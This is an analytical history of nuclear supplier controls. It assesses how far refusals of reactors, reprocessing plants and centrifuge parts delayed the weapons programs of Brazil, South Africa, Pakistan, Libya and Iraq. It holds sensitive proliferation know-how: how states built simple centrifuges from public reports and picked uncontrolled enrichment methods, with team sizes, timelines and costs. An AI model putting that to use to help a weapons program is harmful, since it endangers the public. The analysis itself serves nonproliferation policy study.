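Brazil had similar ambitions. According to the Wilson Center, a government plan of September 1974 called for both enrichment and reprocessing, though only for civilian purposes at that stage. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with power reactors and the plants for a complete fuel cycle, all under IAEA safeguards.

Brazil wanted centrifuges from West Germany, which shared that technology with Britain and the Netherlands through Urenco. The Dutch vetoed the transfer, according to the encyclopedia article *Brazilian Navy Nuclear Program*. West Germany instead offered the jet nozzle, which separates isotopes in a fast stream of gas and had worked only in the laboratory. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) notes that after fifteen years, Brazil's agreement with West Germany had produced little except an unfinished reactor and an unsuccessful jet-nozzle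 program.

The United States pressed West Germany to restrict its nuclear transfers to Brazil, and by late 1978 President Ernesto Geisel had responded by authorizing a secret program outside safeguards, which built small centrifuge plants. In 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil had enriched uranium to 20 percent, according to the Fandom wiki article *Brazil and weapons of mass destruction*. In 1990 his successor, Fernando Collor, closed the military's nuclear test site and exposed the military's plan to build a bomb.

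The Dutch veto of the centrifuge sale hurt Brazil's civilian plans, since the country got a few small centrifuge plants in the 1980s instead of an industrial one. Its effect on Brazil's ability to build a bomb is less clear. Inspectors would have monitored a German-built plant, and a government that wanted weapons would have had to deceive or expel them. Blocking the sale may have replaced that large, safeguarded plant with smaller secret ones that came later and were not inspected.

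### South Africa's early start

South Africa developed its own enrichment process before suppliers cut it off. It mined a great deal of uranium and hoped to earn more by selling it enriched. Its scientists got encouraging laboratory results in 1969 with a vortex tube, which separates isotopes by spinning gas inside a stationary tube. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said in a 1995 conference talk that construction of a pilot plant began in 1971, the whole plant was running by March 1977, and it produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978.

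South Africa developed the enrichment process itself, but many of its nuclear scientists had trained in the United States and Europe, and a German company had compared its own enrichment method with South Africa's. The country also kept importing equipment after embargoes began.

The United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor in 1976. Two years later a new American law blocked fuel for the Koeberg power station, although South Africa had already paid for some of the enrichment. Stumpf argues that these cutoffs probably pushed South Africa towards the bomb and cost the United States what little leverage it had. But his own dates suggest that the cutoffs did not start the program. The government approved work on a nuclear explosive in 1974, officially for peaceful uses such as construction, and the enrichment plant was already well advanced by 1976. The cutoffs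 may still have influenced the decision around 1977 to turn the explosive into a weapon, but Cuban troops had been arriving in neighboring Angola since 1975, which would have alarmed the government in any case.

Enrichment still held up the program. South Africa finished its first full-scale device in 1977 with a dummy core of depleted uranium because the pilot plant had not yet made enough highly enriched uranium, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Resources on South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The first device with a highly enriched core was ready in November 1979. An uncontrolled chemical reaction in the gas had shut down the plant that August, and it produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. No other country had run such a plant, so South Africa had nobody to learn from. The next device was not ready until December 1982.

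South Africa built six devices, and Stumpf puts the total cost at about $200 million. He concludes that neither cost nor technology is an insurmountable barrier for a reasonably industrialized country with modest aims. South Africa's aims were modest, since the program produced less than one weapon a year. Robert Kelley, an American weapon engineer who inspected the program, studied it for SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. The institute's summary describes the result as credible explosives made "for little purpose and too late".

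South Africa also scaled back its commercial plans. It had wanted to build a very large plant to export enriched uranium but could not find foreign investors, so it built one to supply the Koeberg nuclear power station, with less than a tenth of the planned capacity. That plant closed in 1995 because its uranium cost too much.

### When switching saves time

| State | Start | First known result | Time |
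|---|---|---|---|
| China | Soviet experts leave, August 1960 | Weapons-grade uranium, January 1964 | 3.5 years |
| Argentina | American fuel cutoff, 1978 | Enrichment announced, November 1983 | About 5 years |
| South Africa | Pilot plant begun, 1971 | Highly enriched uranium, January 1978 | About 7 years |
| Brazil | Secret program authorized, 1978 | 20 percent enrichment announced, 1987 | About 9 years |

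Each country would have needed some of these years even with willing suppliers, so any delay was shorter than the times given here. The times are also measured from different starting points, and Argentina and Brazil may have succeeded some time before they announced it.

China was quickest largely because it already had a second route under way. When Soviet help ended, its enrichment plant was partly built and its reactor barely started, so it could put its effort into the plant.

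Switching to an older method also helps, particularly if suppliers no longer watch it closely. Argentina could use gaseous diffusion, which other countries had proved decades before. But governments had usually abandoned such methods for good reasons. Gaseous diffusion uses far more electricity than centrifuges do, though this matters less to a government that wants a few bombs than to one that wants cheap reactor fuel.

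Staff matter at least as much. Before they switched, all four countries had nuclear institutes whose staff could move between projects. Argentina had been building its own research reactors since 1958. A country that had planned to buy a finished plant and train its engineers while the seller built it would have no experienced staff to reassign.

Switching saves much less time when the new method is unproven, as Brazil found with the jet nozzle, or when the new route depends on the same suppliers. Argentina and South Africa both needed foreign equipment for their supposedly independent programs. Refusing the two countries reactor fuel did not delay these programs considerably, but tighter controls on this equipment might have.

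These four cases probably make substitution look easier than it is, because all four countries eventually enriched uranium. Romania never completed a replacement for the Western technology it stopped buying, and South Korea's later enrichment experiments could not produce enough for a bomb. Among the four successes, the time needed to replace a refused item varied widely with the item. Chinese chemists were making their own uranium hexafluoride within four months, while Brazil's secret program took up to nine years from its authorization to reach 20 percent enrichment with centrifuges.

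## Building centrifuges without imports

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, concluded from the history of twenty countries' programs that the basic centrifuge of the 1960s is "within reach of nearly all states". He thinks most countries could build simple centrifuges themselves, as Brazil did, without buying anything that suppliers control. If he is right, supply-side denial has lost most of its power to prevent or slow enrichment, which is usually the slowest part of building a uranium bomb.

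### Small teams and a simple machine

In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), Kemp reports that of twenty countries that had acquired centrifuges, seventeen started with small, simple machines that export controls do not effectively restrict. Fourteen countries developed such machines without foreign help to a level suitable for making weapons. (In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary of Kemp's article by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives the number as thirteen.) According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

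Among the programs with known dates, developing a basic centrifuge ready for mass production took 25 months on average, give or take 11. American and British teams both started in 1960, and neither had more than fifteen technical staff. Their engineers knew almost nothing about centrifuges and used metalworking tools that a college workshop might have today, but each team had a design ready for mass production in about fifteen months. Australia's program, the slowest independent one, took almost six years to get a working cascade, a set of connected centrifuges in which the gas flows from one to the next, but it started with three people and never had more than six.

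These teams could build on a lot of earlier work. Soviet scientists and captured Germans and Austrians had perfected the basic design in 1953, and the prisoners took their knowledge of it home three years later. West Germany hired two of them, and Dutch engineers learned the main ideas from one in a long conversation at a conference. The US Atomic Energy Commission then paid Gernot Zippe, one of West Germany's two recruits, to rebuild the machine in Virginia, and released his reports to the public. According to Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, the allies agreed in 1960 to keep centrifuge work secret, but by then most of the basic information was already out.

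Almost all the independent programs that followed relied on Zippe's reports. Kemp also notes that the United States deliberately gave the technology to Britain in 1960 and let Israeli students work with American centrifuge experts in the 1970s and 1980s. Some of these programs therefore had foreign help. But Zippe's reports are still public, so a country starting today would have the same advantage, along with better machine tools and computers.

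### What American analysts expected in 1960

Government analysts had much the same worry more than fifty years before Kemp. In *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons*, Levin, Hatch and Von Halle (1960) of Union Carbide, a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, sorted countries into three classes by their industry and technical skills and estimated how long each would need. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes the declassified study and a summary of the longer estimates that Union Carbide made in 1964.

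| Class of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without American know-how | 1964 estimate, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Y: limited industry | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Z: little industry | Egypt, Cuba (1960); Egypt, Pakistan (1964) | 8 years, with help from a class X country | Could not do it alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

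Cost estimates varied widely. An Atomic Energy Commission paper of April 1960, in a National Security Archive (2022) collection, cites a study that estimated that a centrifuge plant would cost about $17 million and that twenty to thirty countries had the skills to build one. Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964), in *Nth Power Evaluation*, put a small weapons facility, including preparing the uranium and making the metal parts, at about $43.5 million, plus $4.5 million a year to run it. They expected better centrifuges to cut these costs by as much as three quarters, but thought that until then the expense would be "quite a burden" for a class Z country. They estimated the money and labor each class of country would need by adjusting American requirements for the country's level of industry, so their figures for a country like Egypt were educated guesses.

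The time estimates rose between 1960 and 1964, even though Union Carbide's own small team had built centrifuges and run a cascade in those years. The company's analysts knew how quickly that work had gone and still thought that an advanced country starting without American knowledge would need eight years to get a weapon. This is evidence against Kemp, but the analysts were mostly thinking of better machines than Zippe's original centrifuge, which they included only for comparison and did not consider feasible even for a small plant. They were probably too pessimistic about it, since the Soviet Union had opened a plant with machines of this basic type in 1957, unknown to the Americans.

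The time forecasts look reasonable for the few countries where they can be checked. Brazil, in class Y, took about nine years from authorizing its secret program to announcing 20 percent enrichment. Pakistan, in class Z, produced highly enriched uranium in 1983, eight years after A. Q. Khan took centrifuge plans from Urenco. But two cases are a weak test, and neither milestone exactly matches the one the analysts used.

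Centrifuges did not spread nuclear weapons as rapidly as some had feared. In Time's *Atoms at Retail*, Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee warned that better centrifuges now allowed "many nations" to make the material for a bomb. Only Pakistan has since made its first bomb with centrifuges. Levin and his colleagues were more careful in 1964, expecting a class Y country without access to advanced centrifuge research to prefer plutonium because the open literature explained that route better. Israel and India, both in that class, used plutonium for their first weapons.

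### From a machine to a plant

Kemp's average of 25 months covers the work up to the point when a centrifuge is ready for mass production. The program then has to make the machines in large numbers, connect them and keep them running. In 1960 Union Carbide's analysts knew of nobody who had successfully run even two centrifuges together, and they expected that problem to take up an important part of the schedule. A weapons program also has to make the uranium gas that feeds the machines and convert the enriched product into metal.

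By contrast, the Pacific Northwest laboratory's average for reaching production with centrifuges, given earlier, was fourteen years. Most of the gap between two years and fourteen probably exists because the two figures measure the time to different endpoints. Some of it also exists because several countries in the laboratory's average were in no hurry, since they wanted reactor fuel or merely the option of a bomb. A determined government would therefore need less than fourteen years, but far more than two if its goal is a stock of weapons-grade uranium.

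Kemp replies that mass production is a larger job than development but an easier one. The British built their first pilot plant by hiring unskilled workers, whom he calls "milkmen", to make parts on an assembly line. He estimates that the centrifuges for a small weapons plant might cost less than $10 million in 2012 dollars, and that buildings, piping and controls would account for most of the plant's total cost. The American team also had its cascade running within the same fifteen months. But Britain and the United States already had nuclear weapons and the industry to prepare uranium, so a small team there could concentrate on the centrifuge while other people handled the rest.

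### Which countries could do it

Most of the countries in Kemp's account of independent development were rich or heavily industrialized: the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, France, Sweden, Italy, Japan and Australia. The other four, China, India, Israel and Brazil, were poorer or smaller but already had nuclear institutes. None of these successes shows that a country with neither industry nor nuclear scientists could develop centrifuges independently. Kemp is extrapolating when he says that nearly any country could. The extrapolation is reasonable for tools, because the equipment of a 1960 workshop is now common almost everywhere.

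The sample also consists mostly of successes. Kemp lists Libya among the countries with centrifuge programs, but he says its program never succeeded, so it has no completion time to include in the average. Any country that tried briefly and gave up in secret would be missing from the sample. The 25 months is best read as the time a competent team needs, and it is little evidence of how many countries have such a team.

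Montgomery, who argues that foreign help can backfire, thinks many states lack what they need to adopt a technology even when they can get access to it. In his view, adoption takes money, supporting industries and an organization able to experiment and learn from mistakes. It also takes tacit knowledge. When a complicated machine fails, engineers who did not design it may be unable to tell why, because the drawings seldom explain why the designers chose one material or dimension over another.

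The early history of the centrifuge partly supports Montgomery, since the design first spread through people who had worked on it. But later teams succeeded with little more than Zippe's written reports, so the tacit knowledge needed for the simple machine can't have been very hard to acquire. Montgomery's main evidence comes from the Khan network's customers, who were struggling with a much harder design, which Kemp agrees was a poor choice. We can't infer from their failures how they would have done with a simpler one.

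The two disagree more about organization. Kemp accepts that a government must know how to run a research program, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their institutions. He expects weak institutions to stop only a "small subset" of future programs. Countries with this problem may be a small subset of all countries, but Hymans's work suggests that badly managed governments make up a large share of those that have sought the bomb since 1970. Kemp also says that export controls can make these weaknesses worse. Export controls could therefore still delay many of the programs that worry suppliers most, even if Sweden or Japan could ignore them.

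### Hidden plants

Kemp doubts that suppliers who cannot block a simple centrifuge would find the plant in time to stop it. The United States learned of the Soviet centrifuge plants about thirty-four years after the first one opened. In 1964 American intelligence was sure that China had no centrifuge technology, but Chinese engineers were already working on their second generation of machines. Libya's program went undetected for about sixteen years, and Iraq's came to light only after the 1991 war.

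Imports often exposed nuclear programs. American intelligence was watching Khan, and much of what it knew about Libya's program came from Libya's dealings with him. A member of his network also led investigators to South Africa's centrifuges. A country that buys nothing suspicious leaves fewer such clues. The lack of clues also weakens the "catch-all" rules on unlisted goods, because an exporter can refuse an ordinary item only if somebody already suspects the buyer.

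The Soviet Union and China, however, were unusually hard to monitor because they were vast, closed states that admitted no inspectors. Most countries that might want a bomb today have IAEA inspectors on their territory. Montgomery adds that satellite images and open-source analysts have made hidden sites easier to find, and cites the probable discovery of a secret enrichment plant in North Korea. Detection has probably improved since Kemp's main examples, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how many plants remain hidden.

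### Why so few have built a bomb

Kemp argues that few states have nuclear weapons because most governments do not want them badly enough, not because centrifuges are hard to build. Sweden, Italy, Japan and Australia all developed centrifuges but did not go on to build weapons. He thinks such countries are content to know that they could build a bomb, and value their trade and security ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation more than having one. International norms, including the NPT, also discourage them from going further.

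This argument is convincing for countries that built a centrifuge and went no further, since something other than a lack of technology clearly stopped them from trying for a weapon. It is less convincing for the many countries that never started. Some may have had no interest in a bomb, while others may have believed they could not make one. If export controls helped create that belief, they prevented programs even where their technical effect was small.

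Kemp wants governments to do more to reduce the demand for nuclear weapons, for example by offering security guarantees to threatened states, cutting existing arsenals and making leaders who seek a bomb more likely to face condemnation. He admits that this would require major changes in foreign policy. In his own examples, political pressure worked on Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on American protection, but failed with Pakistan and Iran. Changing a rival's motives may take many years, which is a reason to keep any control that still delays weapons programs.

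### How much delay is left

The 1964 estimates give a rough measure of how long secrecy could delay a centrifuge program. Without American know-how, a class X country would need three more years and a class Y country about two, while a class Z country could not succeed. Kemp's figure of 25 months suggests a similar limit on the delay for capable states today. If a government can develop a simple centrifuge in two years, denying it imports delays its plant by about two years at most, provided it starts at once and can make the parts at home. The delay could be close to zero if its engineers do this work while others are still preparing the uranium.

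Denial can delay a program far longer if its engineers try to copy an advanced centrifuge and need foreign parts to do so. Pakistan spent six years developing such a centrifuge. As long as the engineers persist with the difficult design, suppliers can prolong the delay by refusing to sell them parts. Kemp worries that shutting down smugglers could shorten future delays by leading governments to choose a simpler centrifuge that they can build alone and in secret.

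Suppliers would still have good reasons to withhold some things. Kemp believes that foreign help enabled only two countries, South Africa and Iraq, to get a useful centrifuge capability sooner, and in both cases the help came from experienced German engineers. He also regards the sale of a complete centrifuge plant as a serious danger. Nextgov reports that he would keep controls on high-performance centrifuges and on other routes to a bomb, because those controls still limit what a country can do.

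## Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan sought both plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and suppliers tried to block both. Declassified American and British records show what officials expected these efforts to achieve, which allows a rough estimate of the delay.

### The French reprocessing plant

In January 1972, a month after losing the war that created Bangladesh, Pakistan's new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, reportedly told a meeting of scientists to build a bomb within three years. According to Perkovich (2006), in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them*, Pakistan planned to buy a large civilian nuclear industry, including a reprocessing plant, and train its engineers on it. Munir Ahmad Khan, who ran the atomic energy commission, later said those engineers were supposed to go on to build separate plants to produce bomb material. Perkovich suspects that Pakistan would also have taken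 plutonium from the imported plant if it could have got away with it.

Negotiations with France over the plant began in 1973. After India's test the next year, France insisted on international inspections, and Pakistan accepted them in March 1976 to get the contract. The United States then offered Pakistan attack aircraft if it gave up the plant. Canada announced that it would stop supplying fuel for the power reactor near Karachi.

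France tried to save the sale by proposing a plant that would produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium unsuitable for weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, rejected the change. This convinced the French that he wanted a bomb, and they decided to back out. Accounts differ on when the deal ended, partly because France made its decision in the first half of 1978 and Pakistan announced it only on 23 August.

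In December 1975, American intelligence estimated that Pakistan could have a plutonium device as early as 1978 if it had a reprocessing plant. Pakistan's first bomb material came in 1983, but losing the plant probably caused less than a five-year delay. The 1978 date was the earliest technically feasible one, and France, which signed the contract only in 1976, could hardly have built an industrial plant in two years. If France had finished it between 1980 and 1983, the loss delayed Pakistan by three years at most, and possibly not at all. Even with the plant, Pakistan would have had to get the plutonium past inspectors there and at the reactor.

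The CIA thought in April 1978 that Pakistan might need five years to build its own crude reprocessing plant. That would also have taken until 1983, so switching to uranium probably saved Pakistan little time compared with building that plant, but made success more likely. Plutonium production was delayed much longer. By Koch's dates, it did not begin until 1998, though Pakistan needed plutonium less once it had uranium.

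### Khan's centrifuges

Losing the French plant set Pakistan back less because it had already been working on enrichment for two years. A. Q. Khan had joined a Dutch engineering firm in May 1972, according to a book extract published by Simon & Schuster. The firm belonged to a major contractor for the Dutch partner in Urenco. After India's 1974 test, Khan wrote to Bhutto offering to help with enrichment, and the two met that December.

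Dutch officials became suspicious, and in October 1975 Khan lost his access to enrichment work. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) reports that he left on 15 December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly a hundred suppliers. Perkovich writes that he returned to Pakistan in January 1976. Khan soon quarrelled with Munir Khan's commission, and in July Bhutto gave him his own laboratory.

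American analysts were looking for plutonium. The CIA's April 1978 study did not consider enrichment and concluded that even a very crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away". Pakistan first enriched uranium that year, to a low level. Perkovich writes that the French reprocessing plant had become something of a decoy, though Pakistan had not planned it that way. American and Canadian diplomats spent years on the plant while Khan bought equipment for a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta.

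### Refusing the parts

Britain was slow to respond to Pakistan's inverter orders, but it banned the exports in 1978. According to *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023), a set of Foreign Office papers, ministers decided to require a licence for the inverters Pakistan had ordered and then refuse it. Officials advised against telling Pakistan what Britain suspected because they feared it would overreact. In *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023), they argued that Britain also had to approach other possible suppliers. Otherwise Pakistan would order the inverters elsewhere, and a British manufacturer would lose the business without the ban stopping Pakistan from getting them.

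The ban came too late to stop at least one shipment, and Pakistani engineers soon learned to copy the inverters. A study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, reviewed by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, attributed Pakistan's success above all to weak export controls and "the fatalism of Western suppliers".

In November 1978, Britain and the United States asked other NSG members to help. The National Security Archive (2011) counts about 300 American démarches, or formal diplomatic approaches, over the next three years. The Dutch, whose security Khan had breached, cooperated fully. Sweden worried about controlling goods not on the NSG's list. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were "more than adequate", but Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use equipment in West Germany.

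Williamson (1981), in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*, reviewed the campaign for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The aim was to exploit Pakistan's weakness in engineering by forcing it to make parts it would rather have bought. Williamson thought the campaign had been "relatively successful" against enrichment and less so against reprocessing. Switzerland had stopped a supply of centrifuge rotors. France had blocked bellows, a flexible part used in Khan's centrifuge, but only after 1,000 had gone through.

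Williamson's agency helped write the démarches, so he had some reason to judge them favorably. His examples show what Pakistan failed to buy, but not how long those failures delayed its engineers. The CIA had been less hopeful in January 1979, when its analysts thought that Pakistan had probably already obtained all the critical technology and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" the program.

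American forecasts from that month give a rough measure of the delay. Analysts thought Pakistan's plant could be producing enriched uranium by 1982, and that Pakistan could have enough highly enriched uranium for a test by 1983, though 1984 was "more likely". After some 300 démarches, Pakistan had enough for a weapon by 1983, the earlier of the two dates for a test.

This suggests that suppliers' refusals to sell parts did little to delay Pakistan. However, the forecasters may have allowed for export controls. If so, a program without those controls might have finished in 1981 or 1982, so a delay of up to two years is plausible. The 1983 date is also uncertain, because Koch traces it to a newspaper report of Khan's own account in May 1998. Pakistan had just tested its weapons, and Khan had good reason to make his work sound quick.

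Washington also had other priorities. It cut off aid in September 1977 over the French plant, offered to resume it a year later, and cut it again in April 1979 over enrichment. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help, so it eased the direct pressure on Zia while still trying to block sales. When American customs agents caught a Pakistani buyer in 1984 with electronic switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon, a plea bargain let him off with deportation, as the National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (2015) recounts.

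### A difficult machine

Montgomery argues that the stolen centrifuge design itself slowed Pakistan down. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan took the plans, which were incomplete and inaccurate. Khan also lacked the Dutch solution to a vibration problem that could wreck the centrifuges, so his team had to find its own.

Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge. When it dropped that design for Khan's, it had to change all its enrichment plans, which caused further delay. Kemp's figures of six years for Khan's centrifuge and about two for simple ones suggest the choice delayed Pakistan by as much as four years.

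Pakistan probably lost less time than that. Most of the countries in the two-year average had more industry than Pakistan and better-prepared teams. In 1964, Union Carbide's analysts classed Pakistan among the countries that could not build a centrifuge plant alone. If Pakistani engineers had needed four years for the simpler machine, Khan's design would have delayed them by two years. His list of suppliers may also have saved time, though a simpler centrifuge would have required fewer suppliers.

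Export controls may also account for some of the six years. Khan's laboratory opened in 1976 and the démarches began in 1978, so Pakistan was still developing its centrifuge when suppliers started refusing parts. The design problems and the refusals were connected, because Pakistan's complicated design required bellows, which France could then refuse to supply. Adding Montgomery's four years to a separate delay for refused parts would therefore count some of the same time twice.

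Montgomery also blames bad management, including the rivalry between the uranium and plutonium programs and the lack of oversight of A. Q. Khan, who had won his independence partly by attacking Munir Khan's plans for plutonium. Competition between the two organizations must have been wasteful in a country short of trained engineers. But it also meant that Pakistan had a second program under way when France withdrew, much as China had when the Soviet experts left. France's withdrawal would have done more damage if Pakistan had had only a single, well-run plutonium program.

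### What China gave back

In November 1978, while planning its approaches to suppliers, the State Department wrote that it did not believe China would help Pakistan get a bomb. The National Security Archive calls this a serious misjudgment, citing press reports that Chinese nuclear assistance had begun in 1976. According to the Washington Institute, in early 1984 China gave Khan enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs and the design of a bomb that a missile could carry.

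How much time China's help saved depends on how far Pakistan had got by itself. Koch dates Pakistan's first "cold" test, without weapons-grade material, to 1983. If that is right, Pakistan had a design to test before the Chinese one arrived, and China's help mainly produced a better weapon. The National Security Archive puts the cold testing in the two years after 1983, which makes it more likely that the Chinese design mattered. China's uranium gave Pakistan material for a small arsenal sooner, but Pakistan's own plant had already produced enough for a first weapon. China's help in 1984 probably saved a year or two at most, though any earlier help with enrichment could have saved more.

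Estimates of when Pakistan had a usable weapon also vary, from 1986 (Koch) to 1990 (Kroenig and Hymans). Perkovich dates a rudimentary capability to 1987. This four-year range is longer than most of the delays in the table below, which are rough estimates based on the evidence above.

| Event | Likely effect on the first bomb | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| France withdraws the reprocessing plant, 1978 | 0 to 3 years lost | When the plant would have opened |
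| Suppliers refuse centrifuge parts, from 1978 | 0 to 2 years lost | Whether the 1979 forecasts allowed for controls |
| Pakistan chooses a difficult centrifuge, 1976 | 0 to 4 years lost, partly the same years as above | How fast Pakistan could have built a simple one |
| China supplies a design and uranium, 1984 | 0 to 2 years gained | How good Pakistan's own design was |

The two delays caused by suppliers do not add up to five years, because without any denial Pakistan would have used whichever material was ready first. If the French plant could have yielded plutonium by 1980 and an unobstructed centrifuge plant could have yielded uranium by 1981, Pakistan would have had its material in 1980. It actually had it in 1983, so on these figures suppliers delayed Pakistan's bomb material by at most three years, and China then made up some of that time.

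### Selling a plant to Libya

By the mid-1990s, Khan's associates were selling centrifuge equipment abroad. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) describes Libya as the network's most ambitious project. The network offered Libya an almost complete enrichment plant for an estimated $100 million. A Malaysian company made centrifuge parts, and a Turkish one reportedly bought motors and other electrical equipment. Libya also received a workable weapon design, thought to be the one China had given Pakistan.

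Libya never got the plant running. Montgomery attributes this to the same problems that had slowed Pakistan, which Libya was even less able to solve. The network's customers received incomplete plans and used or broken parts for a weak centrifuge, and they lacked the tacit knowledge to fix them. Libya was also slow to start making its own parts. Its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, may have wanted the program partly as a bargaining chip, which would have given him less reason to finish it.

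Libya had not assembled more centrifuges partly because it did not have all the parts. In October 2003, components for several thousand centrifuges of a newer type were still at sea on a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. Libya had done very little with the earlier deliveries, but it is impossible to know what it would have done with a full set.

The network's reliance on similar parts also helped expose Libya. By 2000, American and British intelligence knew that Khan was supplying Libya. They had penetrated the network thoroughly enough to follow the *BBC China*'s cargo from the factory. The authorities stopped the ship at Taranto, in Italy, and seized the components.

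The search missed motors and electrical equipment for the centrifuges, which nobody discovered until the ship reached Tripoli in March 2004. By then it hardly mattered, because Qaddafi had renounced his nuclear program the previous December. The seizure was probably not his only reason. Libya had approached Britain in March 2003, seven months before the seizure, after years of negotiations over lifting sanctions. But after the seizure, Qaddafi could no longer plausibly deny what he had been buying.

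### Did the network slow proliferation?

Montgomery calls the net effect of the spread of centrifuges "a nonproliferation success" because the technology was too hard for most of its buyers and the trade exposed their programs to governments that could then obstruct them or negotiate. Writing soon after the seizure, Braun and Chyba feared, by contrast, that developing countries would increasingly trade nuclear and missile technology among themselves, which would make weapons quicker and cheaper to acquire and eventually make export controls largely irrelevant.

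The claim that the network slowed Libya down implies that Libya would have done better without it. That could be true if Libya had otherwise built a simple centrifuge at home, but Kemp himself names Libya as a country whose institutions held it back. Without the network, Libya more likely would have had no serious enrichment program. The network gave Libya an opportunity it was unlikely to create for itself, which Western intelligence then ended.

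The argument about exposure is more convincing, but it depends on intelligence agencies being well informed and willing to act. They learned of the Libyan deal in 2000 and let the network continue for about three years, which helped them understand it but gave Khan more time to deliver. Exposure also came too late to undo earlier deliveries. According to Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir, Iran had already bought two containers of Pakistani equipment in 1994 and 1995.

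The network's net effect therefore depends mostly on Iran and North Korea. Iran got a poor centrifuge but learned to build it, while North Korea chose a better one and probably made its own parts by 2009. Both gained a route to highly enriched uranium, although North Korea's first test used plutonium. The network probably did more to advance enrichment in those two countries than to delay it in Libya. But its exposure led governments to tighten export controls, which would have made it harder for another seller to do the same.

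## Iraq's nuclear program before 1991

Iraq's nuclear program is the best documented of those that suppliers tried to slow, because Iraq had to open it to inspectors after losing the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up everything connected with nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the IAEA and the UN Special Commission, which was created to disarm Iraq, visited the sites, read the program's progress reports and questioned its staff.

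The press had speculated for years about secret nuclear work in Iraq, but the IAEA recalled that "no hard information was available" when inspections began. Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, left out all its enrichment plants. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, which compiles extracts from the inspectors' reports, describes how Iraqi staff buried equipment, dug it up again and drove it from site to site. They fired warning shots when inspectors photographed one of the convoys. The inspectors found a large collection of documents in autumn 1991. After Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled the country in August 1995, Iraq handed over more than half a million additional pages.

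The IAEA's *Fourth consolidated report of the Director General* (1997) describes the results method by method. Albright's *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) adds his experience as an inspector and interviews with Iraqi scientists and the Germans who helped them. The evidence is most limited on centrifuges because Iraq said it had destroyed most of the papers. Iraqi officials also tended to play down what they had achieved.

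### The French reactor and the Israeli strike

In the 1970s Iraq bought nuclear technology openly, and as a member of the NPT it had to accept inspections. It first asked Canada and France for a reactor that ran on natural uranium, a type well suited to making plutonium. Both attempts failed, partly because suppliers tightened their rules after India's 1974 test. In 1976 France sold Iraq a different research reactor, usually known as Osirak. In 1979 an Italian company equipped a laboratory where Iraqi scientists could practise small-scale reprocessing. Iraq also bought uranium from Italy, Portugal, Niger and Brazil, and did not report the Brazilian purchase to the IAEA.

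Iraq denied that it meant to use the French reactor to make plutonium for weapons, but in 1979 its scientists calculated that the reactor could produce at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. French estimates were reportedly about twice that, and Israeli estimates about four times. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, shortly before it was due to start up.

Iraq soon realized it could not buy a replacement. In the mid-1980s it began designing its own reactor, but suspended the project in 1988 without building anything. It had no heavy water for the reactor, and the enrichment programs needed the same engineers and workshops. The Italian-equipped laboratory eventually separated about 5 grams of plutonium, far too little for a weapon.

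Enrichment became the main route. In late 1981 the government set up a secret office for it under the scientist Jafar Dhia Jafar. Over the next nine years Iraq spent more than $1 billion trying at least five enrichment methods.

### An old method that suppliers did not control

Jafar's office chose electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used and the United States had largely declassified after the war. According to Albright, an Iraqi study in 1981 listed among the method's advantages that the main equipment was not on export control lists and that Iraqi workshops could make the prototypes. The machines also have no fast-moving parts, which suited inexperienced engineers. The IAEA reports that Iraq initially passed over centrifuges and lasers because they were more complex and needed export-controlled equipment. Gaseous diffusion was the second choice, and Iraq wanted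 it mainly to supply partly enriched uranium, which would greatly increase the output of the electromagnetic plants.

| Route | Imported | Refused or held up | Made in Iraq | State in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | French reactor, Italian laboratory | Replacement reactor | Small amounts of reactor fuel | About 5 grams of plutonium |
| Electromagnetic separation | Most buildings of the first plant | Little, since few items were controlled | Prototype machines, the second plant's buildings | 8 of 90 planned machines partly working |
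| Gaseous diffusion | Sample compressors | Many parts were controlled, but the inspectors list no decisive refusal | Barrier tubes | Laboratory work by a small team |
| Chemical methods | Laboratory equipment from France, Sweden and Germany | A full set of French test equipment; pilot-plant equipment | Chemicals and plant designs | Laboratory work |
| Lasers | Little | Advanced lasers and accessories | A test chamber | No uranium separated |
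| Centrifuges | German drawings, parts and machine tools | Some parts; the last machine tools | Mostly stationary parts | Prototype tested, factory unfinished |

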